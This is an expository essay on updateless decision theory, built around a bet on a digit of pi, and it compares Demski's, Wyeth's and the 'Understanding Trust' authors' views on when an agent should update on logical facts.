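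An agent that hasn't computed the digit has a credence of 1/2 that it is even. A commitment to pay is therefore worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 in expectation. If the agent computes the digit first and finds that it is odd, it sees no reason to pay the $100. But a reliable predictor will have foreseen this refusal, so such an agent also gets nothing if the digit is even. If the agent can't commit in advance and expects to choose this way, being able to compute the digit for free costs it $4,950 in expectation.

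*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a version of this puzzle that replaces the original coin with a digit of pi, and credits that version to the computer engineer Wei Dai. The agent has to write its decision procedure before it can compute the digit, but will be able to compute it by the time it receives the offer. If the agent considers both answers equally likely when it writes the procedure, it should apparently write one that pays even when given a proof that the agent has lost.

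Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) turns this into a general rule. In each situation, the agent does what it would have wanted to commit to under its original credences, not its updated ones. The main argument for the rule is that an agent that updates will want to get rid of its own way of choosing. Before computing the digit, it would pay up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to hand over the $100, which an updateless agent would do without the device.

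Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch a proof that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, if payoffs depend only on how it behaves. They don't find the result very satisfying, because a realistic agent can't work out in a single calculation what to do in every possible situation. They also prove a version for an agent that chooses each action separately, but it requires strong assumptions about how well the agent can judge its own decisions.

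### The case for facing the digit

One objection is that the bet may not make sense. If the digit is even, the predictor has to know what the agent would have done after correctly computing that it was odd, but a correct computation could never have given that result. The predictor could pretend that the digit is odd, but only if it prevents the agent from checking. It could also imagine the agent's program with one result changed, but a program may compute the digit in several places, and the prediction could depend on which one the predictor changes.

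One version of the bet avoids this difficulty. Before either side can compute the digit, when both have a credence of 1/2 in each answer, the predictor estimates how likely the agent is to pay if the digit turns out to be odd. If the digit turns out to be even, the predictor pays the agent with that probability. It never has to describe a world in which pi is different. An agent that reliably pays still gains $4,950 in expectation, so updating on the digit needs a better defence than the claim that the bet is impossible.

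Demski offers one in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that the predictor comes back every week, forever, with the same offer about the same digit. The agent's original credences favor paying as strongly in the hundredth week as in the first. But by then the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a possibility it has known to be false for almost two years. Many people who would pay the first time begin to have doubts at this point.

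These doubts are reasonable if the original credences were unreliable. Paying looks worthwhile whenever the agent's original credence that the digit is even was above 1/101. Suppose the digit is 7, and the agent had a credence of 0.02 that 7 is even when it was a beginner at arithmetic. By that credence, paying is worth 0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 100 = $102, even though 7 is obviously odd and paying just loses $100. Demski and colleagues call the starting credences of such an agent "terrible", because a logical inductor can have almost any credences early in its run.

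Bad starting credences can also distort decisions that have nothing to do with the bet. Demski imagines an agent that started with a credence of 1/2 that it was in a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent will refuse the predictor's offer on Earth, even after it learns for certain that there are no lizards. To apply the theory to the digit of pi, we have to assume that the agent started with no credences like this one. But an agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in must start by taking many strange possibilities seriously.

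The critic Cole Wyeth similarly argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that consistency over time can conflict with learning. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, he applies this to artificial agents, which he thinks should update at least until they are smarter and know more than their builders. He describes updatelessness as a willingness to accept a loss in this universe for a hypothetical benefit in another.

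A defender can reply that an updateless agent ignores what it has learned only when its original credences give it a reason to. Demski answers that such a reason isn't always a good one. This seems right for a bounded agent, whose original credences about mathematics may reflect only how little it had thought. But it doesn't show that the agent should refuse to pay in the case of the remote digit, where a credence of 1/2 was sensible and further thought has given no reason to doubt that.

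### Which computations came earlier?

An agent that should trust some of its earlier credences but not others has to choose a point to look back to. For a coin, this is the moment before the toss. Mathematics has no such moment, because at some stage the agent had not yet worked out that 7 is odd, and every later inference changed its beliefs a little. The agent also can't go back to before all of these inferences, since it needs arithmetic to work out that the commitment is worth $4,950. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty among the major open problems of decision theory.

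*Understanding Trust* suggests looking at what the predictor holds fixed. In its example, a predictor will toss a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 if the agent would have given up the $10 on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If there are ten and all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12.

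- If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the agent should take them into account. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, so it should refuse.
- If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen in the practice tosses, it should ignore them and pay, because heads and tails were equally likely before the practice began.

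By analogy, an agent should use its knowledge that 7 is odd if the predictor takes this for granted when imagining what the agent would do, and set aside its knowledge of the remote digit if the predictor allows for both answers. This gives a sensible result in both cases, but the agent has to know how the predictor reasons.

The analogy also requires a list of the agent's possible observations, which is easy to write for coin tosses but not for thoughts. Demski and colleagues propose treating all of the agent's credences at a given time as its observation. A logical inductor has credences in only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence that listed all of its later credences would be too long to be among them. Eisenstat has modified logical induction to handle these long sentences, but Demski and colleagues say several other problems remain.

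### Updating late, or by agreement

Some proposals allow partial or delayed updating. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a family of theories that let an agent revise some of its original probabilities without fully updating on everything it learns. Demski's 2024 essay considers a rule under which the agent's credences always lag behind what it has learned. If the lag is one year, the agent pays the weekly predictor for 52 weeks and then stops. By its original credences, this policy is worth 52 × 4,950 = $257,400, less than paying forever but much more than never paying. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires such a rule, and the rule doesn't determine how long the lag should be.

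His more recent proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), divides the agent's original credences into hypotheses and treats these like parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent updates. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains relative to updating. This limits the lizards' influence, because the agent does nothing for them unless the other hypotheses gain too.

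Suppose "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses. On the original bet, paying gains $10,000 under the first but loses $100 under the second, so there is no agreement and the agent refuses. If the predictor also offers the reverse bet, which pays on an odd digit and charges on an even one, accepting both gains $9,900 under each hypothesis, so the agent pays whether the digit is even or odd. But if a single hypothesis gives each answer a probability of 1/2, the original bet is worth $4,950, and the agent should accept it even without the reverse bet. "The coin is fair" is a natural hypothesis of this kind for a coin toss, but for a digit of pi the agent has to decide whether its ignorance of the answer should count in the same way.
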